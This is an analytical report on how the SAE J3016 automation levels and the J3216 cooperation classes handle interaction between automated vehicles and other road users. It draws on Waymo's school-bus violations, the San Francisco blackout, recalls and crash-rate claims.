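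### The language of driving

SAE itself published a report on this subject, *Unsettled Topics Concerning Human and Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*. Razdan (2020) prepared it with seven contributors from universities, research institutes and an industry consortium. The report belongs to a series on questions that nobody has yet standardized, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not a recommended practice. It therefore shows that people close to SAE had recognized the problem, but it does not commit the J3016 committee to anything.

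Razdan compares driving to a tango between partners who know the rules but may never have met. Drivers have to improvise their cooperation, unlike a factory team that works together every day. They do this through what Razdan calls a "language of driving." They read slight braking, slight acceleration and drifting within a lane, and add eye contact and gestures when those are not enough. The language varies by region. A horn means different things in India and the United States, and some visitors hire local drivers rather than try to learn the language.

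Strangers can cooperate like this only if each can observe and predict the other. Razdan reports that automated vehicles at the time gave people outside no visible sign of their direction, intention or sense of risk. As evidence that this matters, Razdan cites early crash data from California, in which most collisions involved a human driver running into the back of an automated vehicle at low speed. Razdan infers that the human drivers had expected the vehicle ahead to behave like a person. That may be right, but the data don't show what the drivers expected. Without a comparison with ordinary traffic, they also don't show that rear-end collisions were unusually common.

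Another example is a sign that tells drivers to stop at a white line. It could mean that drivers must always stop there, or that they should stop there only if they need to stop. Razdan takes the example from an article about drivers with Asperger's syndrome, some of whom find such signs and other drivers' unspoken signals hard to interpret. An automated vehicle faces the same ambiguity even if it detects the sign correctly.

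The report also describes an attempted solution, a small driverless shuttle that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology fitted with a panel of 128 lights. The panel shows pedestrians green to invite them to cross, stripes to tell them that the shuttle has detected them, and a red cross to warn them not to cross. People who met the shuttle filled in a questionnaire, and their comfort with it rose overall. That doesn't necessarily make them safer, because a person who trusts a green panel may forget to check the next lane. J3016 would class all three patterns as enhancing conspicuity, but only the stripes are close to that, since the other two tell pedestrians whether to cross.

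Razdan recommends that researchers formally define the language of driving using methods from linguistics, and mentions a group in Florida that was starting to do so. Part of the task is theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others beliefs and intentions that differ from one's own. Psychologists test this in children with stories in which a character holds a false belief, and Razdan suggests adapting such tests for vehicles. The second robotaxi would probably fail one, because it never considers that the driver who has pulled in believes the robotaxi is about to move.

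Razdan also recommends that automated vehicles look different from other cars, perhaps through their color, and have a distinct "persona," so that people stop expecting human behavior from them. A vehicle could follow both this recommendation and the first, but the two differ in who has to adapt, and the report doesn't settle how much pedestrians and other drivers should have to.

### Critics concerned with the vehicle's own user

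Most published criticism of the levels is about the person in the driver's seat. It can look like criticism of how automated vehicles treat other road users because it uses words such as "interaction," "cooperation" and "teamwork."

*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, opens with the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018 while Autopilot was in use. Tesla blamed Huang for not paying attention. The article argues that such crashes are foreseeable. Level 2 automates whatever the technology can do and leaves the rest to the driver, which is largely watching, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't watch a machine attentively for long. The article compares the driver to a member of a two-person team who has never seen the instructions, may have to finish the job at any moment, and will take all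 the blame if it goes wrong. It argues that the levels describe "who does what" when the important question is "how to work together," meaning how the driver and the automation work together. It mentions pedestrians only near the end, among the people whose lives depend on the vehicle.

The same is true of *Toward AI standardization* (2025). The paper says J3016 makes clear who is primarily responsible for controlling the vehicle but lacks detail on how the human and the system work together from moment to moment. Its main example is the driver taking back control after a stretch of automated driving.

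Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has made two proposals. One, in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), would officially define a marketing term that J3016 excludes. A Level 2 feature that can also turn at intersections or take highway ramps would be Level 2+, and lawmakers would regulate it like Level 3. Other road users matter to this argument because a supervising driver has the least time to react when the car turns across oncoming traffic. If the car makes a hundred good left turns and then pulls out in front of someone, the driver is unlikely to brake in time. But the category depends on which maneuvers the feature performs, and Koopman's concern is whether a human can supervise it.

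In an earlier proposal, from 2021, Koopman offered a set of modes for the public, while engineers would keep using the levels. In Assistive mode the human drives. In Supervised mode the vehicle drives and the human watches the road. In Automated mode the human may ignore the road but remains responsible for matters such as seat belts and cargo. In Autonomous mode no human is responsible for safety. A fifth mode covers road testing by trained staff. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion piece in favor of such modes, calls the levels "hopeless for general public education." The modes make a user's duties easier to understand, but they would not distinguish the two robotaxis on the narrow street, since both would be Autonomous.

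Kim and colleagues cover the widest range of complaints. They held a three-hour workshop with seven experts at a 2023 conference and reviewed media coverage and owner's manuals. Manufacturers use the levels in advertising, but in the manuals they use brand names such as Autopilot and Super Cruise instead. When manufacturers and policymakers need to be precise, they describe specific features. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any car with a Level 3 system had reached the European market.

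They recommend describing what a system can do, and where, separately from what the human has to do, and replacing the level numbers with a few named modes for the public. They also concede that it is hard to propose a clearly better taxonomy. The researchers acknowledge that seven European experts are a small sample, but for the question of other road users, the choice of perspectives matters more than the sample size. The workshop's groups represented end users, technology professionals and policymakers, and the end users in its scenarios were people who buy and drive cars. No group represented pedestrians or cyclists.

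| Critique | Whose dealings with the vehicle | Remedy | Would it tell the two robotaxis apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayton and Stilgoe | Everyone on the street | State the conditions a system needs | Yes, if the conditions include what oncoming drivers do |
| Razdan | Pedestrians and other drivers, as well as users | Define the language of driving | Yes, once a definition exists to test against |
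| Communications of the ACM | The driver | Design for teamwork between driver and automation | No, neither has a driver |
| Koopman | The driver | Define Level 2+; use modes in public | No, both are Autonomous |
| Kim and colleagues | Drivers, makers and policymakers | Describe capability and human role separately | Only if capability includes interaction |

The critics in the lower rows were trying to solve a different problem, one that has killed people, so none of this is a fault in their work. But a regulator that adopted every reform they propose still could not tell which robotaxi will block a street.

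### A taxonomy of roles

A defender of J3016 can accept the example of the two robotaxis and argue that it is no objection, because the levels sort designs by who does the driving and were not meant to measure skill. A hospital's duty roster likewise shows which surgeon is on call, and it is not defective for leaving out how well the surgeon operates.

People also need J3016's division of roles between driver and system. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, begins with the reader's role and explains that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. Regulators rely on the same distinction. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the US Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automated driving. Whether a car needs a pedal depends first on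 whether anyone aboard might have to press it, regardless of how well the car negotiates with other road users.

Making the levels depend on driving skill would also do harm. If SAE demoted the second robotaxi to Level 3 for driving poorly, the police, the passengers and the insurer would wrongly infer from the label that a fallback-ready user was standing by. Under the present rule, at least, the answer to "who is driving?" doesn't depend on how well the vehicle is driven.

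At least one critic, Koopman, agrees with much of this. In the *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021), Koopman warns readers to take the standard for what it says, not for what some author might want it to say or what might seem best for safety. In a 2022 post, Koopman adds that no government should write the levels into safety regulations.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who calls the levels a bad measure of competence. Readers are at fault for inferring competence from a level, but SAE is partly to blame because it chose consecutive numbers for categories that it says are unranked. Letters or names would have misled fewer people, and SAE could switch to them without changing any definitions.

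Another part of the criticism holds even if J3016 is treated as a taxonomy of roles. To divide up a job, the standard needs a complete account of it. SAE's list of driving subtasks includes being noticed but not reaching an understanding with someone, so it is unclear who does that part of the work. Suppose the second company improves its robotaxi by having it call a remote assistant whenever it has waited for a minute. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees an oncoming driver waving the vehicle through, and tells it to proceed. Under J3016 this is remote assistance, as when an assistant recognizes an empty bag in the road, and the ADS still counts as performing the complete driving task, even though a human read the wave and accepted the offer. If this happens on every narrow street, the company's staff are doing most of the negotiating, yet the vehicle is still Level 4, the same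 as a competitor's vehicle that negotiates without help.

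## Driverless cars at stopped school buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs a fleet of robotaxis that it describes as Level 4. In late 2025 the cars made news twice. In Austin and Atlanta they drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and in San Francisco they stood still in the street after a power outage had put out the traffic lights. Both episodes look like failures to deal with other road users, and partly they were. But a robotaxi can break a traffic law or block a street for several different reasons:

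- Perception: the vehicle fails to detect or recognize something.
- Rule-following: it recognizes the situation but doesn't do what a fixed rule requires.
- Negotiation: it misreads what other road users intend, or fails to settle with them who goes when.
- Fleet operation: the company's remote staff, charging or software releases let the vehicle down.

Only negotiation failures are failures of interaction in the narrow sense that traffic researchers use, though one kind of failure can lead to another.

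### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, they may not proceed until the bus moves again. This rule replaces negotiation between drivers and children, so young children don't have to judge whether a driver has seen them, which they do poorly.

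On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta toward the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators judged that similar earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

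Austin had better records because its school district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016. The cameras recorded Waymo cars passing stopped buses 19 times between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district complained to Waymo of 1.5 violations a week.

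Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files for a recall. Its software includes features that keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A version dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

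In these cases the car had detected the bus and had stopped or was stopping, so perception was not the main problem. The failure was one of negotiation, because the software misread the situation between the car and the bus. It made room for the bus, which is sensible almost everywhere else, when the law required the car to remain stopped.

Stopping and then going is also dangerous, because a child at the curb could easily think the car is giving way, as drivers who stop usually do. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

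### The recall and what came after it

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between November 5 and November 17, the company updated all the affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after November 5, the day Waymo wrote to reassure the district. The cameras recorded the last of the 19 on November 14, so all five fell within the rollout, and some of those cars may still have had the old software, although Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes the five as coming after the updates.

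The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were going to and from school. On November 24, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo declined to suspend service, and according to Axios it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. On December 10 it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them.

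The fault may not account for every violation either. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations that it had linked to the fault, the earliest from September 25, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations since August. At least seven of the Austin violations therefore had another cause or had not been traced to the fault.

Violations continued after the update. By mid-January 2026 the Austin total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. The higher total means five more violations in two months, a lower rate than the earlier 19 in twelve weeks, but the two months included winter vacation. In an article on file with the Oregon Legislature, a school official describes supplying seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, after which there were "another two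 or three violations."

One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up students on the opposite side of East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four passenger vehicles drove past the bus while the car waited. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it.

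This would have happened even if the November update had worked perfectly, because the car stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer. The software's uncertainty about the signals was a weakness of perception, and the wrong answer was a failure of fleet operation. Negotiation played little part. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a car that copied the surrounding traffic would also have broken the law.

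In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query," which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) dates the opening to November 6. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA said most of the violations came after Waymo had finished the update. In Austin's tally up to mid-January, however, 19 of 24 came before it, so NHTSA must be looking at a different set of cases.

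Waymo replied that it had made important improvements and had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Some violations may have gone uncited in those eight months, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer. Schools also close for the summer, which leaves fewer opportunities for violations. Eight months without a citation is still a large improvement on 1.5 a week in one city.

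### Dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

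When a traffic signal goes dark, drivers have to settle among themselves who goes when. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Under the usual American rule for four-way stops, everyone stops, the first to arrive goes first, and drivers who arrive together yield to the one on their right.

This works at a quiet crossing of two small streets. At a wide junction with several lanes on each side, people quickly lose track of who came first. If cars arrive on all four sides at once, each has another on its right, so under the rule all of them must wait. Somebody then has to edge forward or wave another car through. Pedestrians have lost their walk signal too and cross when they see a chance. San Francisco's police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, which restored a fixed order, but only for road users who could read an officer's gestures.

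The cars could evidently recognize dark signals in general. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday, although Bloomberg captioned a photograph of one car as "unable to detect traffic lights." Before some crossings, the car sent remote assistance a request to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when the fleet was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

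A backlog like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. In a hypothetical fleet, 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each car still drives as well as before.

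Robotaxis also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars before others. That is difficult if the company's software and remote assistants treat each car as independent. The four-way stop poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since no car can solve it alone.

It is harder to tell how much of the trouble came from negotiating with other drivers. Waymo reported the number of successful crossings but not how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. Some may have received an answer from a remote assistant and then failed to find a gap, like a robotaxi that waits at a narrow street until nobody is coming. From outside, a car waiting for a remote assistant looks the same as one yielding, so the drivers around it have to guess. Whatever the cause of the delay, this is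 a failure of interaction because the car has not shown what it is going to do.

As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that a car can factor in an outage when it approaches a dark signal and cross "more decisively." The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

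If the cars sent fewer requests, the assistants would have less work, but the cars would cross busy junctions with less human checking. Whether that is a loss depends on how good the checks were, and at the school bus in January the mistake was in the human check.

### Other failures in 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with other road users. On July 4, some ran out of charge and held up traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, the company paused service in the city during a storm after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had already recalled its software in May because it could let a car drive onto a flooded road (NHTSA, 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle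 to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*). A June recall covered up to 3,871 vehicles whose software could let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*).

| Episode | Perception | Rule-following | Negotiation | Fleet operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, fall 2025 (the recalled fault) | Detected the bus | Drove on too early | Misjudged whether it was in the way | Software release introduced the fault |
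| Austin, January 12, 2026 | Unsure about the bus's signals | Drove on too early | No sign of failure | Wrong answer from remote assistant |
| San Francisco outage, December 2025 | Recognized dark signals in general | No known failure | Unclear, but stopped cars were hard to read | Backlog of requests |
| San Francisco, July 4, 2026 | Not the cause of the stalls | Not the cause | Not the cause | Cars ran out of charge |
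| San Francisco floods, November 2026 | Possibly misjudged the water | Not the cause | Not the cause | Cars in service as streets flooded |

A driver stuck behind one of these cars would have had trouble telling whether the outage, an empty battery or a flood had stopped it. A count of blocked streets would therefore be a poor measure of how well the cars interact with other road users. The count would fall if Waymo charged its cars more carefully, even if they handled those interactions no better than before.

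### What "Level 4" told the public

NTSB investigators note that Waymo calls its system Level 4, which they explain as driving "without human intervention" within restricted areas or conditions. Neither episode shows that the label was wrong.

But a parent in Austin who looked the term up in August 2025 would not have learned whether the cars obeyed stop arms, and might reasonably have assumed that they did. The phrase "without human intervention" doesn't indicate that a person in Michigan might decide whether a bus had its signals on, which J3016 counts only as advice. Waymo's cars were also Level 4 before the August software release, while they had the fault, and after the update.

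In San Francisco, the Level 4 label was accurate but just as uninformative. A car that stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on was arguably doing what Level 4 requires, because J3016 accepts a stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition, however many people it delays.

The operational design domain (ODD) could have conveyed some of the missing information. If Waymo had agreed to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running, its ODD would have excluded those hours, and parents could have learned this from it. By Waymo's account, dark signals were inside the ODD because the cars were designed to handle them. But whether the fleet could handle hundreds of dark signals at once depended on how many requests the remote staff could answer, which a description of roads and weather would not cover.

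### Crash rates

Waymo's safety record was good despite these episodes. Around the time of the school-bus recall, the company reported 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91 percent fewer serious ones, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also cited about 92 percent fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The fleet had expanded to 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the 2025 figures don't establish how it performs now.

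Neither episode contradicts the crash rates, which count collisions per mile. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault, and a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or blocks an intersection for an hour, adds nothing to the crash count.

However, the lack of collisions is weak evidence that the passings were harmless. Even if one illegal passing in ten ended in a collision, a run of 12 without any would still happen about 28 percent of the time (0.9^12). Waymo's stronger argument is that a car passing a bus could still detect a child and brake, since all its sensors were working. This ability lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo reported that the injuries were minor.

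Waymo may also be right that its cars now illegally pass stopped school buses less often than people do. Human drivers do so often, an estimated 42 million times a year according to Education Week. But their mistakes are mostly independent, while a single software release gave more than 3,000 Waymo cars the same fault. Shared software also let Waymo correct all the cars in under two weeks, which is not possible with human drivers.

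A fair comparison of the two groups would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group met, as well as how many it passed. A rate per mile would be misleading, because a robotaxi that drives mostly at night meets few school buses. Austin's cameras record the cars that pass, and Waymo's driving logs could show how many times its cars stopped and waited.

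## SAE J3216 and its classes of cooperation

Robotaxis blocked each other during San Francisco's power outage, and they might have cleared some of those jams by exchanging messages about which one should move first. SAE has a separate taxonomy, J3216, for this kind of "cooperative driving automation," in which machines communicate with one another to help an automated vehicle drive. Traffic signals, pedestrians and ordinary cars can also take part if they have a compatible device. J3216 divides cooperation into four classes, A to D, according to what the devices exchange and what the receiver must do in response.

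### The 2025 edition

SAE published the first edition of J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation*, in May 2020 (SAE, 2020). The second edition, published in July 2021, changed only the graphics (SAE, 2021). The current edition is dated April 14, 2025 (SAE, 2025).

The scope statement in earlier editions required only that the main vehicle have a driving automation feature switched on. The 2025 edition also requires that vehicle to carry a communication device, and requires devices belonging to pedestrians, cyclists and road operators to be compatible. SAE also deleted a sentence that excluded trip planning, but this changes little because the scope now refers to the dynamic driving task (DDT) as J3016 defines it, which excludes trip planning. All three editions include a caveat that driving automation does not need cooperation to be safe.

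The four original classes still appear to be in force. The 2025 scope statement mentions sharing status, sharing intent and seeking agreement, but not Class D, prescriptive cooperation. The 2020 scope statement also left out Class D, even though that edition included it, so the omission is not a sign that SAE has dropped the class. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on roadside control of automated vehicles, still attributes all four classes to J3216.

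### What each class sends and requires

An EU-funded taxonomy of automated mobility reproduces the definitions of Classes A, C and D from the July 2021 edition, and Connected Automated Driving's *Glossary* defines all four.

| Class | What the sender transmits | Typical senders | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | Its position and speed, and what it perceives | Any equipped road user or roadside device | Nothing |
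| B, intent-sharing | What it plans to do | Automated vehicles, traffic signals | Nothing |
| C, agreement-seeking | Proposals, acceptances and rejections | Automated vehicles, roadside devices | Accept, refuse or propose something else |
| D, prescriptive | Instructions to particular road users | Transportation authorities, fleet operations centers | Comply |

SAE sums up Class A as "Here I am, and here is what I see." In one example from FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), a roadside device at a crosswalk alerts nearby vehicles to an approaching pedestrian. An automated vehicle may use this information along with data from its own sensors, or ignore it.

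Class B messages describe the sender's plans, but they place no more obligation on the receiver than Class A messages do. According to *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023), a study of highway merging, the receiver need not accept the information, and the sender carries out its plan regardless of how the receiver responds.

In Class C, a vehicle can also propose what another vehicle should do. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) specifies that the participants need the ability and the authority to agree to a plan. Even after they agree, circumstances may keep a vehicle from following the plan, so each vehicle has to drive competently whatever the others do.

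According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), Class D relies on an earlier understanding that the receiver will obey certain commands in certain circumstances. It does not depend on the receiver's willingness.

The European standards body ETSI describes a softer version of this duty in its *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). The sender needs special permission from an authority, and the receiving vehicle checks the instruction before acting on it, so in practice the vehicle must comply only once the message has passed the checks. Without them, anyone with a transmitter could stop a car by posing as the police. ETSI lists protection against cyberattacks as an unsolved problem for this class.

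### Two equipped cars

The narrow street shows what the classes add. Suppose two Level 4 cars approach opposite ends of a 200-foot stretch that has room for only one of them. Each is driving at 15 miles per hour, or 22 feet per second, and would take about nine seconds to get through. The northbound car is 66 feet from the narrow part, and the southbound car is 110 feet away. The southbound car could wait in an empty parking space on its side. The messages below are invented, and real ones would be coded data.

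| Class | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| A | Northbound car | Position: 66 feet before the narrow part. Speed: 15 mph. One car following. |
| A | Southbound car | Position: 110 feet before the narrow part. Speed: 15 mph. Empty parking space ahead on the right. |
| B | Northbound car | Plan: enter the narrow part in 3 seconds, leave it in 12. |
| B | Southbound car | Plan: enter the narrow part in 5 seconds, leave it in 14. |
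| C | Northbound car | Request: northbound car goes first, southbound car waits in the parking space. |
| C | Southbound car | Response: accepted. |
| C | Northbound car | Confirmation: maneuver starts now. |
| C | Both cars | Status: maneuver in progress. |
| D | City's roadside unit | Instruction to southbound car: wait in the parking space. Instruction to northbound car: proceed. |

With Class A messages, each car can receive the other's status before its sensors have a clear view, but the messages don't include planned maneuvers. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) warn that a vehicle with only status information may drive too cautiously and react abruptly.

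The Class B messages show that the two cars' plans conflict, because both plan to be in the narrow part between the fifth and the twelfth second. Either car could change its plan, but neither has to, and if both wait, neither moves. Wang, Lu and colleagues describe a similar deadlock at an intersection without signals, where two automated cars each avoid a collision by waiting for the other.

Class C cooperation lets cars agree on the order. The sequence in the table follows *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), which builds on SAE and ETSI principles. In that design, cars that are not coordinating broadcast their planned path at least once a second. After confirming an agreement, they send status messages every tenth of a second until the maneuver ends. The messages identify both cars and the maneuver so that simultaneous agreements do not get mixed up.

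The southbound car could also refuse, for example because the parking space is too short, or propose going first itself. ETSI also allows a vehicle to open with an offer to help, as a human driver does by pulling in unprompted. A car can also accept a request without answering it, by changing the path it broadcasts. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) calls protocols of this kind implicit, because each vehicle has to infer from the other's data whether they have agreed.

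The agreement in the table does not cover the car following the northbound one. If that car is equipped, it can join the negotiation, but ETSI expects agreements among more than two road users to take several rounds of proposals. If the following car is not part of the agreement, the southbound car might pull out of the parking space as soon as the first car has passed and meet the second.

In Class D, the roadside unit tells both cars what to do, and they comply without negotiating. If both cars belonged to the same company, its fleet operations center could send the instructions instead.

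### An oncoming driver without equipment

Now suppose the southbound car has a human driver and no communication device. The driver slows and pulls into the parking space to let the northbound robotaxi through. This is an offer, and the robotaxi could accept it by moving forward. But J3216 has no class for this exchange, or for a flash of the headlights, because it covers only communication between machines.

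The classes can still describe the information that equipped machines exchange about the driver. A roadside camera unit could send a Class A message that an unequipped car is slowing and moving toward the parking space. FAME's *Supporting CDA feature* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one automated vehicle identifies a pedestrian in a crosswalk, predicts the pedestrian's path and sends this information to a second vehicle. Such a message would be useful if a van were blocking the robotaxi's view, but the robotaxi would still have to work out whether the driver was giving way or just parking.

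The other classes help even less:

- Class B: the robotaxi can broadcast its plan to go first, but the driver does not receive it.
- Class C: the robotaxi can agree with an equipped car behind it that both will go through together, but the driver is not a party to this.
- Class D: the city can order the robotaxi to wait, but it can direct the driver only by ordinary means such as a red light, which ETSI compares to a prescriptive message.

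A human-driven car whose driver has a device can share its status, but J3216 does not include it in planning for Class C. The car cannot take part in Class D because the device does not control it.

Encounters like this will remain common, since ETSI expects vehicles with very different equipment to share the road for a long time. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues write that negotiating future paths may often be infeasible in such mixed traffic, and that cooperation may not go beyond Classes A and B.

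The class would therefore not help much in choosing between the two hypothetical robotaxi companies, one whose vehicle accepts a human driver's offer to let it pass and one whose vehicle waits until nobody is coming. If both added Class C communication, their vehicles would get past equipped cars equally well, but the second company's would still wait when a human driver pulled in for it.

### Combining a class with a level

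J3016's levels describe a system's relation to its user, and J3216's classes describe cooperation between machines, so a vehicle can have both a level and a class. *Cooperative Driving Automation* (2023), a paper by the research and advisory firm VSI Labs, gives the example of a Level 4 feature that is also Class C because it can seek agreement. A traffic signal that broadcasts its current phase and when it will change has Class A and B features but no level, because it doesn't drive.

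Not every combination is possible. VSI Labs reproduces SAE's table of levels and classes from the 2021 edition:

| Class | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Limited | Yes |
| B | Limited, because the driver may override the stated plan | Yes |
| C | Not applicable | Yes |
| D | Not applicable | Yes, in specific circumstances |

At Levels 1 and 2, a human is still driving and may intervene at any time, so the system cannot commit the car to a plan. From Level 3 up, the system drives, so it can keep an agreement or follow an instruction.

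According to Connected Automated Driving, each successive class involves more cooperation. This order is not necessarily a scale of ability, although *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes a platform for testing automated vehicles, calls the classes "levels." A Class D vehicle may need less skill at negotiating than a Class C vehicle, since someone else has made the decision for it. A vehicle with no class might deal with cyclists and hesitant drivers better than either.

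Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a better way to judge the result. They sort coordination methods by how much of the decision each vehicle keeps, and warn readers not to confuse this with the level of driving automation. They then judge every method by the same criteria: safety (nothing bad happens, such as a collision), "liveness" (something good eventually happens, such as every car getting through), and measures of quality, such as average delay.

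On the narrow street, a robotaxi that waits forever is safe but fails the test of liveness. Two Class B cars that keep giving way to each other also fail it, and a Class C car could fail it by refusing every proposal. A vehicle's class indicates which messages it can use, and these tests would have to show whether it uses them well.

### Individual, cooperative and collaborative vehicles

Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, build J3216's classes into a larger scheme that also covers mines, harbors and farms. They distinguish three types of vehicle by whether the vehicle works with others and whose goal it pursues.

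| Type | Goal | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Its own | Ego-sensing, connected |
| Cooperative | Its own, with help from others | Status-sharing, intent-sharing, agreement-seeking, prescriptive |
| Collaborative | One shared with other vehicles | Coordinated, choreographed, orchestrated |

An ego-sensing vehicle relies on its own sensors. A connected vehicle also uses data from cloud services or infrastructure, but does not communicate directly with nearby vehicles. A cooperative vehicle does communicate directly with them. In the example for agreement-seeking, which is similar to the narrow street, two vehicles approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends and negotiate a plan for crossing it. Each has its own destination and could have managed without the other's help.

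Collaborative vehicles have a joint task, such as moving gravel. If a truck signals to a digger that it is full, the two are coordinated. If the truck is designed to leave at a certain weight and the digger is designed to fill whatever truck is parked beside it, they are choreographed and need no messages. If a central system directs both, they are orchestrated.

Class D in J3216 covers both a road authority that diverts strangers' cars around a crash and a company that directs its own fleet. The distinction between cooperative and collaborative vehicles separates these different cases. Warg and colleagues would move most fleet operations to the orchestrated class, because the company's vehicles serve a common goal. The same technology can then fall under different types. For example, trucks in a close convoy are collaborative if they are making a joint delivery, but cooperative if they met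 on the highway and will part again.

The scheme is no better than J3216 at describing interaction with people who have no equipment. The choreographed class covers joint action without messages, but only between machines designed to work together. A robotaxi that interprets an oncoming driver's movements and responds with its own would count as ego-sensing, as would one that waits until the street is empty.

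### A test of prescriptive cooperation

*VP-AutoTest* describes research on cooperative driving as largely confined to simulation, because cooperation requires very stable communication and few researchers have the hardware. SAE has tried to make testing easier. Its *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a Class D system in which infrastructure directs merging vehicles, and includes a procedure for testing it in simulation or on a test track.

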